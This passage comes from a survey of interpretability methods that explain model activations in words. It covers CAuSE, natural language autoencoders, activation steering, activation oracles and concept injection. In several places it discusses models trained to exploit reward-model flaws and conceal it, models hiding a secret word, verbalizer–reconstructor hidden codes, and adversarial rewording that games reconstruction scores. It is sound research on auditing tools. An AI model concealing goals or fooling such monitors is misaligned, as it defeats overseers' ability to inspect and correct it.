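If the loss reaches zero over all pairs of inputs, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network with respect to the trained variable. But this guarantee doesn't cover how the network worked before training. In the previous section's AND example, the explanation was false until a step of this training made it true. IIT therefore builds an explanation into the network, while DAS looks for one that is already there. IIT makes sense for someone who can retrain the network and already knows how it should compute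 the answer. It doesn't help a researcher find out what an existing model has learned, because the training may remove what they wanted to find.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a similar goal for language models without requiring a complete causal model. Under its definition, the training procedure must produce models whose explanations predict the effects of interventions. An explanation's relevance scores must predict, within a set tolerance, how much an output's score will change when someone masks a word or changes a concept variable. The definition covers only the kinds of intervention that the training supports, so an explanation could meet it and still mislead about others.

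### CAuSE, a text explainer trained with swaps

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) uses interchange interventions to train a model that, unlike a rotation matrix, gives explanations in words. It explains classifiers of images paired with text. The classifier stays frozen. Its encoder turns the input into an activation *c*, and its head, C₁, turns *c* into probabilities for the labels.

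The explainer receives *c* as well. A small network converts *c* into a form that GPT-2, a small language model, can take as its first token, and GPT-2 writes an explanation. An aggregator then turns GPT-2's output scores back into a list of the same length as *c*, and a second head, C₂, with the same design as C₁, predicts the label from that list. The explanation is thus meant to lie on the path from the activation to the label. Training minimises the sum of four terms:

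L = L_φ + L_TS + L_IIT + R_match

- L_φ is GPT-2's error in reproducing a reference explanation.
- L_TS measures how far C₂'s label probabilities are from C₁'s on the same input.
- L_IIT measures the same distance after a swap, in which a random 20% of the neurons in both heads take their values from another input.
- R_match measures the difference between the weights of the two heads.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trained on about 9,000 examples of judging whether a picture supports a sentence, 7,000 memes that may be offensive, and 6,000 questions about pictures. People wrote the reference explanations, except those for the memes, which GPT-4o wrote. Nobody knows the classifier's real reasons, so L_φ rewards the explainer for giving reasons like those a person or GPT-4o would write, which may not be the classifier's own. To reduce this problem, they used the reference explanations only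 where the classifier was right.

To test the result, they altered *c* until the classifier changed its label and checked whether the explainer's label changed to match. The score combined how often this happened with how often the explainer produced a usable label. The full method outscored both the version trained on L_φ alone and the version trained on L_φ and L_TS in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. The margin varied a lot. For one classifier on questions about pictures, the full method scored 40 and the better of the other two versions scored 11, while for another classifier on memes the scores were 66.0 and 65.6. All runs used a single random seed.

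This test checks only the label, so an explanation with the right label and an invented reason would score just as well. One classifier answered yes when asked whether a picture showed a storm, and CAuSE gave the explanation "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier relies on a shortcut. They may be right, but they didn't test this by showing the classifier a colour version of the picture. Two human raters also judged how well 150 explanations justified the classifier's predictions. The full method averaged 2.49 out of 5, compared with 2.29 for the version trained on L_φ alone.

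The training doesn't test the reasons either. All the swaps happen inside the two heads, after the text, so they don't change the explanation's words or test what those words stand for. The aggregator also uses GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary, not just the words it writes, so information about the label can reach C₂ without appearing in the explanation.

According to the CAuSE paper's abstract, the explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier, which would make the explainer the simpler, high-level model. But one of the paper's definitions reverses this relation, and the proof treats the classifier as the high-level model before concluding that each is an abstraction of the other. The relation can hold in both directions because training pushes C₂ to become a copy of C₁. Two identical heads respond alike to matching swaps, but neither is simpler than the other or expressed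 in human concepts.

The proof also assumes that GPT-2 and the parts around it return *c* unchanged, which Bandyopadhyay and colleagues derive only for an idealised case with two neurons. Even if this were true in general, it would not support the explanations, because a system that returns *c* unchanged meets the condition whatever text it produces. The better scores are evidence that swaps help the explainer track the classifier's label, but they give little evidence that the sentences describe the classifier's reasoning.

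### Language models that predict interventions on themselves

An explainer can also learn to state the outcome of an intervention directly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) run many swaps on a language model, then train a copy of it to predict the results. Natural language autoencoders instead learn to write descriptions from which another model can reconstruct the activation.

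For example, the model reads "Paris is the capital of" and would continue with "France". The researchers take an activation from its run on "Rome is the capital of" and insert it at a particular position and block of layers. They then give the copy the original text, the location of the swap and the inserted activation, which goes in as if it were a word. The copy has to say whether the output changes and, if so, what it changes to. Its loss is the usual one for language models, minus the log-probability of the correct description:

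Loss = −E[ log *p*(outcome of the swap | question about the swap) ]

With Qwen3-8B as the model under study, a trained copy of Qwen got both parts right 64.0% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B reached 54.1% after the same training, and Qwen without this training reached 5.0%. Models can therefore learn to predict such experiments, but prompting an ordinary model to do so rarely works.

Qwen's ten-point lead over Llama seems to come from having activations similar to the ones being explained, which a closely related model would have too. Li and colleagues attribute the lead to *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can. But when they trained models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100 and Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, which is no real difference.

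A prediction such as "the output changes to Italy" is easy to check, because anybody can run the swap. This is an advantage over CAuSE, whose reasons come with no such test. But the prediction is narrower than a translation, because it covers only what the activation would do in one place in one sentence, and we still have to infer what the activation represents. An explainer that is wrong in about a third of cases also can't replace the experiment when the answer matters, and Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations with more rigorous methods in high-stakes settings.

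There is a further complication if the explainer is supposed to describe itself. Li and colleagues keep the original model as the thing to be explained, while training changes the copy. A model trained to explain its own behaviour may end up describing how it behaved before the training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, investigated this with changes to the input instead of the activations. They asked Qwen3-8B, for instance, whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without the hint in the prompt. The correct replies came from the model's behaviour before training, and never changed. The loss had a second term to keep the behaviour itself from drifting:

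Loss = explanation error + λ × KL(original behaviour ‖ current behaviour)

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Some behaviour drifted anyway, so that the old and new behaviour called for different explanations. When this happened, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour, rather than the old behaviour it had trained on, 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgments of people's stories and 63% on refusals. With λ set to zero, behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

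Guo and colleagues then tested the model by swapping activations at many layers and positions. They measured how much each swap changed the model's answer and how much it changed the model's explanation of that answer. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the second term. A high correlation shows that the same places in the network affect both the answer and the explanation, as we would expect if the explanation draws on the computation that produces the answer. It doesn't show that both use the same information at those places.

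*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also relies on changes to the input. It makes a single edit to a prompt, so that any change in the model's decision must come from that edit, and checks whether the model's explanation reflects the edit's influence. Edits to a prompt are easier to make and understand than changes to an activation. They can show that a hint affected an answer, but not which internal state carried the hint's influence or whether a description of that state is correct.

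## Can explanations written in ordinary language be tested by intervention?

An explanation in ordinary language doesn't specify what an intervention should do. If somebody writes that a neuron represents "years", a researcher still has to work out on which task the model's behavior should change, and how, when the neuron's value is changed. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) worked out such predictions for explanations that GPT-4 had written in an earlier project. That project covered about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

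They first checked the explanations without intervening, using 300 neurons whose explanations had scored very well in the original project. The neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that fitted their explanations, and only 50% of the phrases that activated a neuron fitted its explanation.

Huang and colleagues then tested the explanations by swapping neuron values between prompts. For example, GPT-2 XL should continue "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a group of neurons carries the year, giving those neurons the values they take on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues built tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, and swapped the neurons with the best-scoring explanations for each concept. Except for numbers, this had about as much effect as swapping randomly chosen neurons. Choosing neurons by how closely their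 activity tracked the concept worked far better, so GPT-2 XL did have neurons that mattered for these tasks, but choosing neurons by their explanations mostly failed to find them. Swapping a single neuron never changed the model's behaviour.

That result covers only one old model and one way of writing explanations, but part of the problem was the language itself. More than 30% of the explanations contained "related to", and it is unclear whether an explanation such as "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" covers 1995. Huang and colleagues suspected that a programming language would work better. In 2026, Anthropic kept ordinary English and trained a second model to turn each explanation back into an activation, so researchers can intervene by editing the words.

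### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has two parts, and both start as copies of the model they are supposed to explain:

- The *verbalizer* gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. The activation itself goes into the prompt in the place of one word's embedding, which is the list of numbers that normally stands for the word. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
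- The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the text, without the original input, and outputs its best guess at the activation.

Training adjusts both parts to minimise the reconstruction error:

Loss = E_h E_z ‖ *h* − Rec(*z*) ‖²

Here *h* is an activation scaled to length one, *z* is a text that the verbalizer writes about *h*, and Rec(*z*) is the reconstructor's guess at *h*. E is the average over activations and over the texts the verbalizer might write. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a string of words and can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. It writes descriptions, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

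Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖ *h* − Rec(*z*) ‖² / E‖ *h* − *h̄* ‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and a score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English. In some early runs, the verbalizer's output degenerated into garbled text while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train the verbalizer and the reconstructor on examples first. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model might be thinking at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. This step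 alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned from the guesses. So the explanations are readable because of Claude's guesses, and training on reconstruction accounts only for the further improvement.

Even a perfect reconstructor would leave some correct information unrewarded. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example with an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. A text that correctly describes it as horizontal rules out two of the four. But right and left average out to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no closer than it would be without the text. In general, the lowest possible loss for a text is

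2 − 2‖ μ(*z*) ‖

where μ(*z*) is the average of the activations that the verbalizer describes with *z*. In the example, μ is zero and the loss is 2 with or without the text. Lek and colleagues propose a variant, Flow-NLA, that also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise. Knowing that the activation is horizontal then helps. In three open models, this kept substantial gains in useful information, while false claims grew more slowly and the writing had fewer defects.

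### Editing the explanation

The intervention uses the reconstructor to turn a change in wording into a change in the model's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues demonstrate it on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends its second line with "rabbit". They test whether it has planned this rhyme by the end of the first line:

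1. Take the activation *h* at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, and let the verbalizer describe it. The description mentions a rabbit repeatedly.
2. Edit the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
3. Run the original and the edited description through the reconstructor.
4. Subtract to get Δ = Rec(edited) − Rec(original).
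5. Add Δ to the activation at the line break, at a chosen strength α, and let the model write on:

*h* → *h* + α ‖*h*‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

*Steering* means adding a vector to an activation to change what a model does. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels any error that the reconstructor makes on both texts. The formula also replaces the length of Δ with α times the length of the activation, so the explanation determines the direction of the added vector but not its length.

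With α at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often. The steering succeeded about half the time. Fewer than 80% of completions ended in either word, because some partly broke down into text such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

We would expect these results if the model had planned to rhyme with "rabbit" and the edit had changed its plan. But the edited description contains the word "mouse" many times, so the reconstructor might have produced a vector that makes the model more likely to write "mouse" in any context, whether or not it had a plan.

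The experiment on rewards avoids this problem. The system prompt contains a formula that gives a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one, and the user asks for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number. With the formula, it almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. At the bracket that closes the formula's tag, the verbalizer's descriptions mention that even numbers earn a reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in five such descriptions, averaged the resulting vectors and added the average at that position only. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions.

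The model gave odd numbers more often with the edit than with a random vector added instead, so the change wasn't just due to disturbing the activation. Every answer was still a number. This result is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit doesn't contain the answer. The edited text is about a penalty on even numbers, and the model has to use that information to arrive at an odd one.

How often Opus 4.6 gives even numbers, though, depends heavily on the size of the formula's reward and on small details of the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the setup a toy setting and couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

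In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) ran a larger test of the same procedure on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. Such models often stop to check their work, in paragraphs that begin with words like "Wait". The verbalizer's description of a paragraph break usually ends with a prediction of what comes next. Vitenko replaced this with one of two fixed predictions: a sentence like "Wait, let me double-check that" (the "doubt" text) or the next step of the solution (the "continue" text). Vitenko applied each edit once, at a strength of 0.25. The table shows how often the next paragraph opened with doubt.

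| What the model wrote next without steering | No edit | "Doubt" text | "Continue" text | Random vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 35.1% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| A "Wait" paragraph | 96.5% | 96.7% | 74.2% | 94.1% |

Each edit pushed the model in the direction its wording implies, and comparing two opposite edits is a stricter control than a random vector. But this test has the same weakness as the rhyme experiment, because Vitenko counted a paragraph as doubtful if its first sentence contained a word such as "Wait", and the doubt edit contains that word. The result also depends on the low steering strength, since with stronger steering even the control edits suppressed doubt.

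### Could the text contain a hidden code?

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code. The text might then pass information to the reconstructor that a human reader doesn't see, or that isn't in the words' ordinary meaning. If so, editing the words would not have the effect a human editor expects.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by rewriting explanations and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions and condensing the explanation to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more. But these two rewrites also remove information that a reader could see, so the larger drops aren't clear evidence of a code.

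The tests rule out a code in the order of the passages or the exact choice of words. They are much weaker against a code made of false statements. Suppose the verbalizer writes "sword" whenever the text mentions a mirror, and the reconstructor has learned to treat "sword" as "mirror". A careful French translation would still mention a sword, so the code would probably survive.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this kind in small artificial models. The models read stories and market scenes generated from templates, so Dingeto knew whether each claim was true. Dingeto changed one claim at a time and called a claim *grounded* if the change made the reconstruction worse. In all five standard training runs, the NLA developed wording that was grounded but false. One code used a slot in the template that the model had not yet read when Dingeto recorded the activation,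 so the wording could not have described the activation's contents.

Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbalizer. For the coded slots, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. This is a better test than paraphrasing because a code that the verbalizer and reconstructor learned together fails when one of them is replaced. The artificial models are tiny, and their NLAs show that a code can develop without degrading the English, but they are no evidence that Anthropic's larger NLAs use codes.

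### How much of the text is true?

Many of the claims in NLA explanations are false, and some are easy to catch. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary of the method, shows an explanation of the carrot couplet that quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. More often the errors are close to what the text says. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage didn't mention.

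Broad claims are more reliable than specific ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring words.

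The NLAs for open models do worse. Lek and colleagues checked the four that Anthropic released for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and found that between 76% and 93% of claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. Yet a second language model that read only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. An explanation can therefore be informative even when the text doesn't support most of its claims.

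Training for better reconstruction doesn't seem to make the explanations more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a roughly constant rate of false claims during training. Lek and colleagues retrained three open NLAs and saw unsupported claims increase as reconstruction improved. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% before reconstruction training to 7.6% at the end. These studies use different models and judges, so the rates aren't comparable.

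The most revealing experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* prepared the NLA's two parts on notes in which Claude had been told to make false statements related to the text. After the full training, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. One likely reason is that Claude still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and much of an activation concerns the latest word. An NLA prepared only on the part of the notes about the end of the text reached 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a regular way, forming a code that the reconstructor could learn.

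Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor can be used to identify true claims by deleting claims one at a time and measuring the increase in reconstruction error. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. They call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims because these differences were so noisy.

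Dingeto's results on a released Qwen NLA are even less encouraging, with only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims grounded. The true figure is probably higher, because the test misses many claims that the reconstruction does depend on. But the reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it relies on the general topic. In a separate test on a small model, Dingeto let an adversary reword false explanations to get the best score, which removed about 87% of the penalty for their being false. A good reconstruction score therefore does not protect against a verbalizer that has an incentive to mislead.

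Researchers can reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase of training in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. Even the short phase made the verbalizer worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had injected into the activation. This may be because an injected concept isn't in the text, so rewarding accuracy about the text doesn't train the verbalizer to mention it.

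All of these checks concern claims about the input. Claims about what a model does with the input matter most for understanding the model, and they are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine an explanation that makes two claims: that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to find the right activation, the reconstructor doesn't need the second. Replacing the second with a false account of the state's purpose wouldn't lower the reconstruction score, as long as the new wording didn't move the reconstructed vector. In the terms used earlier for translators, reconstruction can reward a text for picking out a state without testing what the text claims about the state's role.

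Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating explanations as hypotheses and testing them by other means. They did this when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations kept describing the user as a native Russian speaker, so the researchers searched the training data and found examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Šekrst and Geld agree with the advice but argue that it is hardest to follow where it is most needed. Researchers can settle why a model answers in Russian by checking its training data, but they may have no independent record to check for a hidden goal that nobody deliberately gave the model.

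### What a successful steer establishes

Steering tests something that reconstruction doesn't, because it measures how the original model responds. When changing "reward" to "penalty" changes the model's answers, the reconstructor must have turned those words into a direction that affects the model roughly as a reader would expect. This doesn't show that the verbalizer's original description was correct.

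Suppose the verbalizer had wrongly described a plan to rhyme with "squirrel". A researcher could change "squirrel" to "mouse", reconstruct both versions and steer with the difference. The vector would still contain whatever the reconstructor associates with "mouse", so the model might well write "mouse" even though the explanation was false. To rule this out, a researcher could make the same edit in descriptions known to be wrong, or in texts written without looking at the activation. If those steer equally well, success is evidence about the reconstructor, not the verbalizer. Vitenko acknowledges not having tried hand-written texts. The edits in Vitenko's experiment also worked even though the NLA had an FVE of only 0.30 on reasoning text, so steering can succeed even when the translation loses most of the activation.

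Šekrst and Geld make a related point about the reward experiment, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take as evidence that the explanation captures the model's belief about what earns a reward. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a new line in the prompt about a penalty. In that case, the experiment shows only that something at this position influences the choice of number. This could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer, since all three would respond to the steering in the same way.

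*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) measures how far successful steering can be from anything the model does by itself. It uses *function vectors*, which are averages of the outputs of selected components on prompts that demonstrate a task. One vector made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and another made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. Both models did this on prompts whose examples had been shuffled so that they no longer demonstrated the task.

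For comparison, they recorded the model's activations on the same prompts with the examples in the right order. Copying these over at the last word of the prompt, in the chosen layer and every later one, made the model prefer the right answer by a certain margin. The other interventions achieved the following shares of that margin:

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the natural activation | 1.4% | −1.5% |
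| Add the steering vector at its usual size | 54% | 82% |
| Add the same vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The usual steering vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. So steering worked without putting the model into the state it is normally in at that layer when doing the task.

The study also shows that a random vector can be too weak a control. In Qwen, the steering vector achieved 54% and a random vector of the same length achieved 18%, but three non-random vectors of that length, including one for a different task, achieved between 61% and 67%. In Llama, none of the comparison vectors came close to the right one. The reward experiment's control was a random vector, so we can't tell which of these two cases applies to it.

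Shih and colleagues didn't test NLAs, and they studied only one task and one layer in each model. The required state could also be spread over several layers or words, so if the natural activation fails at one place, that doesn't show that the model has no such state. Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something similar when, instead of adding a difference, they replaced the activation at the line break with the reconstruction of the "mouse" text, scaled to the original activation's length. Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. In Claude Haiku 3.5, they used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning, and the same replacement consistently produced "mouse". The Haiku result is arguably better evidence of a plan because it doesn't depend on choosing a strength, though the edit still contains the word "mouse".

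A more convincing test would check whether the model uses the edited value in later computation. Shih and colleagues did this with a model they trained to track a state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They altered the model's internal representation of the current state but left the written text alone. The model's next state followed from the altered state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they kept the edit but changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had only pushed the model towards a particular answer.

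The reward experiment could use the same idea. An odd answer is currently ambiguous because Opus 4.6 also gives odd numbers when there is no formula, so the edit may have turned the reward into a penalty or just erased it. The edited position comes before the user's request, so the same vector can be tested with a different request. If the user asks for an even number, a model that has lost the information about the reward should give one, while a model that now represents a penalty on even numbers should shift towards odd ones.

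## Do such explanations describe the model's state or guess from its input?

A translator that writes text is itself a language model, and every activation it reads comes from some input. If the translator can roughly infer that input, it can describe it as any reader would, whether or not the model being explained reached the same conclusion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) calls this *text inversion*. The result resembles the human simulator, except that the translator must first recover the input from the activation.

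On most inputs, a faithful description of the model's state and a good guess from its input are the same. They differ when a researcher changes the state but not the input, or when the model has information that its input doesn't show.

### Tests that a reader of the input can pass

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked whether common tests of these translators require the activations at all. One question, for example, is which currency is used in a country that the input mentions. A Llama model trained to answer questions about activations averaged 64% correct, as did an ordinary Llama that saw the input instead of the activations. They then trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations, and an ordinary Llama given the reconstructions also averaged 64%. So a translator could pass these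 tests just by reconstructing the input and answering from it, although this doesn't prove that any translator does.

Li and colleagues tested this by training predictors on biographies of invented people, then giving them inputs that contained little more than a name. When the invented facts suited the names, the translator named the person's country correctly 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and trained a new predictor on the result, accuracy fell to 3%. The translator's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the new predictor had learned, so the translator was mostly guessing from the names. Its accuracy was zero when the countries and foods were made up.

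They also tried the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the translator but not to the predictor. A faithful translator would have had none of these facts to report, but this one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. None of its correct answers could have come from the predictor, though some were probably lucky guesses, since the translator had learned at most ten possible answers per attribute.

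The same doubt affects one of the most impressive results for NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the reward model that scored its answers, and to conceal this. It had learned about the flaws from fabricated documents describing an Oxford study. The NLA's explanations mentioned the flaws, and sometimes the Oxford study, even on prompts that mentioned neither. Text inversion can't account for that. But the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn on the same knowledge in its own weights instead of reading it from the activation. An auditor might find the explanation useful either way, but it is a translation of the activation only if the verbalizer read the knowledge from there.

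### Activation oracles

A translator that has never learned the secret avoids this problem. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained translators on activations from an ordinary model, then used them on altered copies of that model. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes activations together with a question in English, such as "Is this statement true?", and writes an answer. It starts as a copy of the predictor. The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation *v*, and after the oracle's second layer, its own activation *h* at the placeholder becomes

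*h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

The direction of the addition therefore comes from the predictor, and its length from the oracle. Training uses about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions that the predictor was following, such as what tone they told it to adopt
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting up to 20 words or word fragments that came just before or after the activations.

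The last kind makes up most of the examples, and half of those train the oracle in text inversion, because it has to reproduce the preceding text. Too much of this training can interfere with answering questions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar oracles on millions of sequences of preceding text, some ignored the question on one test and tried to reproduce the text instead.

The main tests use models that have learned information missing from the prompt. In one, researchers fine-tune a model to play a game in which it gives hints about a word, such as "moon", but never says it. Karvonen and colleagues took activations from prompts that didn't contain the word and asked the oracle for it. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On questions about invented people with shuffled facts, oracles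 for open models reached about 14%, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but the answers were in neither the input nor the oracle's training. That makes them better evidence of translation than an average of 64% on questions such as what a country's currency is.

Another way to remove the input's contribution is to subtract it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA the difference between the activations of a model fine-tuned to keep a word secret and those of the original model. If both models read the same prompt, the prompt's own contribution largely cancels, and the remaining difference comes from the fine-tuning. This method recovered the secret word for most of the models they tried.

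Questions about a model's reasoning have no hidden word to check the answers against. Bauer and colleagues had Claude split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Training on such questions raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. They also asked why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. Given the last 50 activations, the original oracle scored 2.1 out of 5, higher than the model itself scored when asked with the full text in view. But they note that in many settings an investigator can learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

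### Wrong answers and silences

An oracle answers fluently even when it has no information to base its answer on. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a way to tell when an answer is right. They tested four oracles on the secret-word game, where between 17% and 65% of answers were correct. Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number did not help separate right answers from wrong ones, and one oracle's stated confidence was higher on average when it was wrong.

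The best method was to list the 20 possible words and compare the probabilities that the oracle gave them, but an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no such list. The next best was to ask twenty times and count how often the most common answer appeared. Bauer and colleagues found that keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but discarded about four-fifths of the cases. Agreement is less helpful against text inversion, because an oracle that recovers the input and draws the obvious conclusion from it will give the same answer every time.

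It would seem sensible to train the oracle on the very model under suspicion. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make it worse. They trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word, then asked them to find the word in activations. The effect was clearest for models that gave hints and whose fine-tuning had consisted only of the game:

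| Oracle's training activations came from | Hidden word recovered |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

A probe could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to report it. These oracles may have learned to disregard the word because it was present throughout training but was rarely the answer to a question. On models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

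The 94% partly reflects easy cases, because some of these activations came from the hints, and a person could often guess "moon" from a good hint. But the oracle trained on the original model also did well when the hint-giving models wrote text with no clues to the word. The experiment shows that an oracle can report information that the text does not reveal, and that if it doesn't mention something, that is poor evidence that the thing is absent.

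### Knowledge that a model doesn't state

A model's input can contain information that the model can't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B about each in 32 wordings. For almost every wording, it did better when it read NLA descriptions of a few activations than when it read the text.

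Qwen's activations evidently contain more about the author than Qwen can express in its output. But this information can also be inferred from the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone. A more capable reader would therefore need the translation less, and a good score here doesn't rule out that the verbalizer partly recovers the text and judges it better than Qwen does.

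Bazzani and Mossing also asked whether a misleading hint had caused an error, which no text states. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. If it got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed. A judge then tried to predict whether it would change from the NLA's description of the activation at the square. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first fifth of the NLA's training, and none of their improvements to the method raised it. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They also cite an earlier comparison in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, predicted the effects of editing a prompt no better than a reader of the transcript.

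That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to read counterfactuals directly from a description, but it doesn't affect tests in which a researcher performs the intervention and observes the effect.

### Planting a concept and asking the model

If a researcher adds a concept to a model's activations, the correct description is known and the input gives no clue to it. The same model can then be asked to explain its own activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study first released in 2025, calls adding a concept in this way *concept injection*. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations while it responded,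 and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

A trial counted as a success if the model said it detected an injection before mentioning the injected word, then named the word correctly and stayed coherent. The order matters because a model steered with the word "bread" may start talking about bread and infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer is no.

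In another experiment, Lindsey injected a word's vector while the model read an unrelated sentence. Claude models could often name the injected word when asked what they were thinking about, and could also copy the sentence when asked to. So they didn't simply mistake the injection for part of the input.

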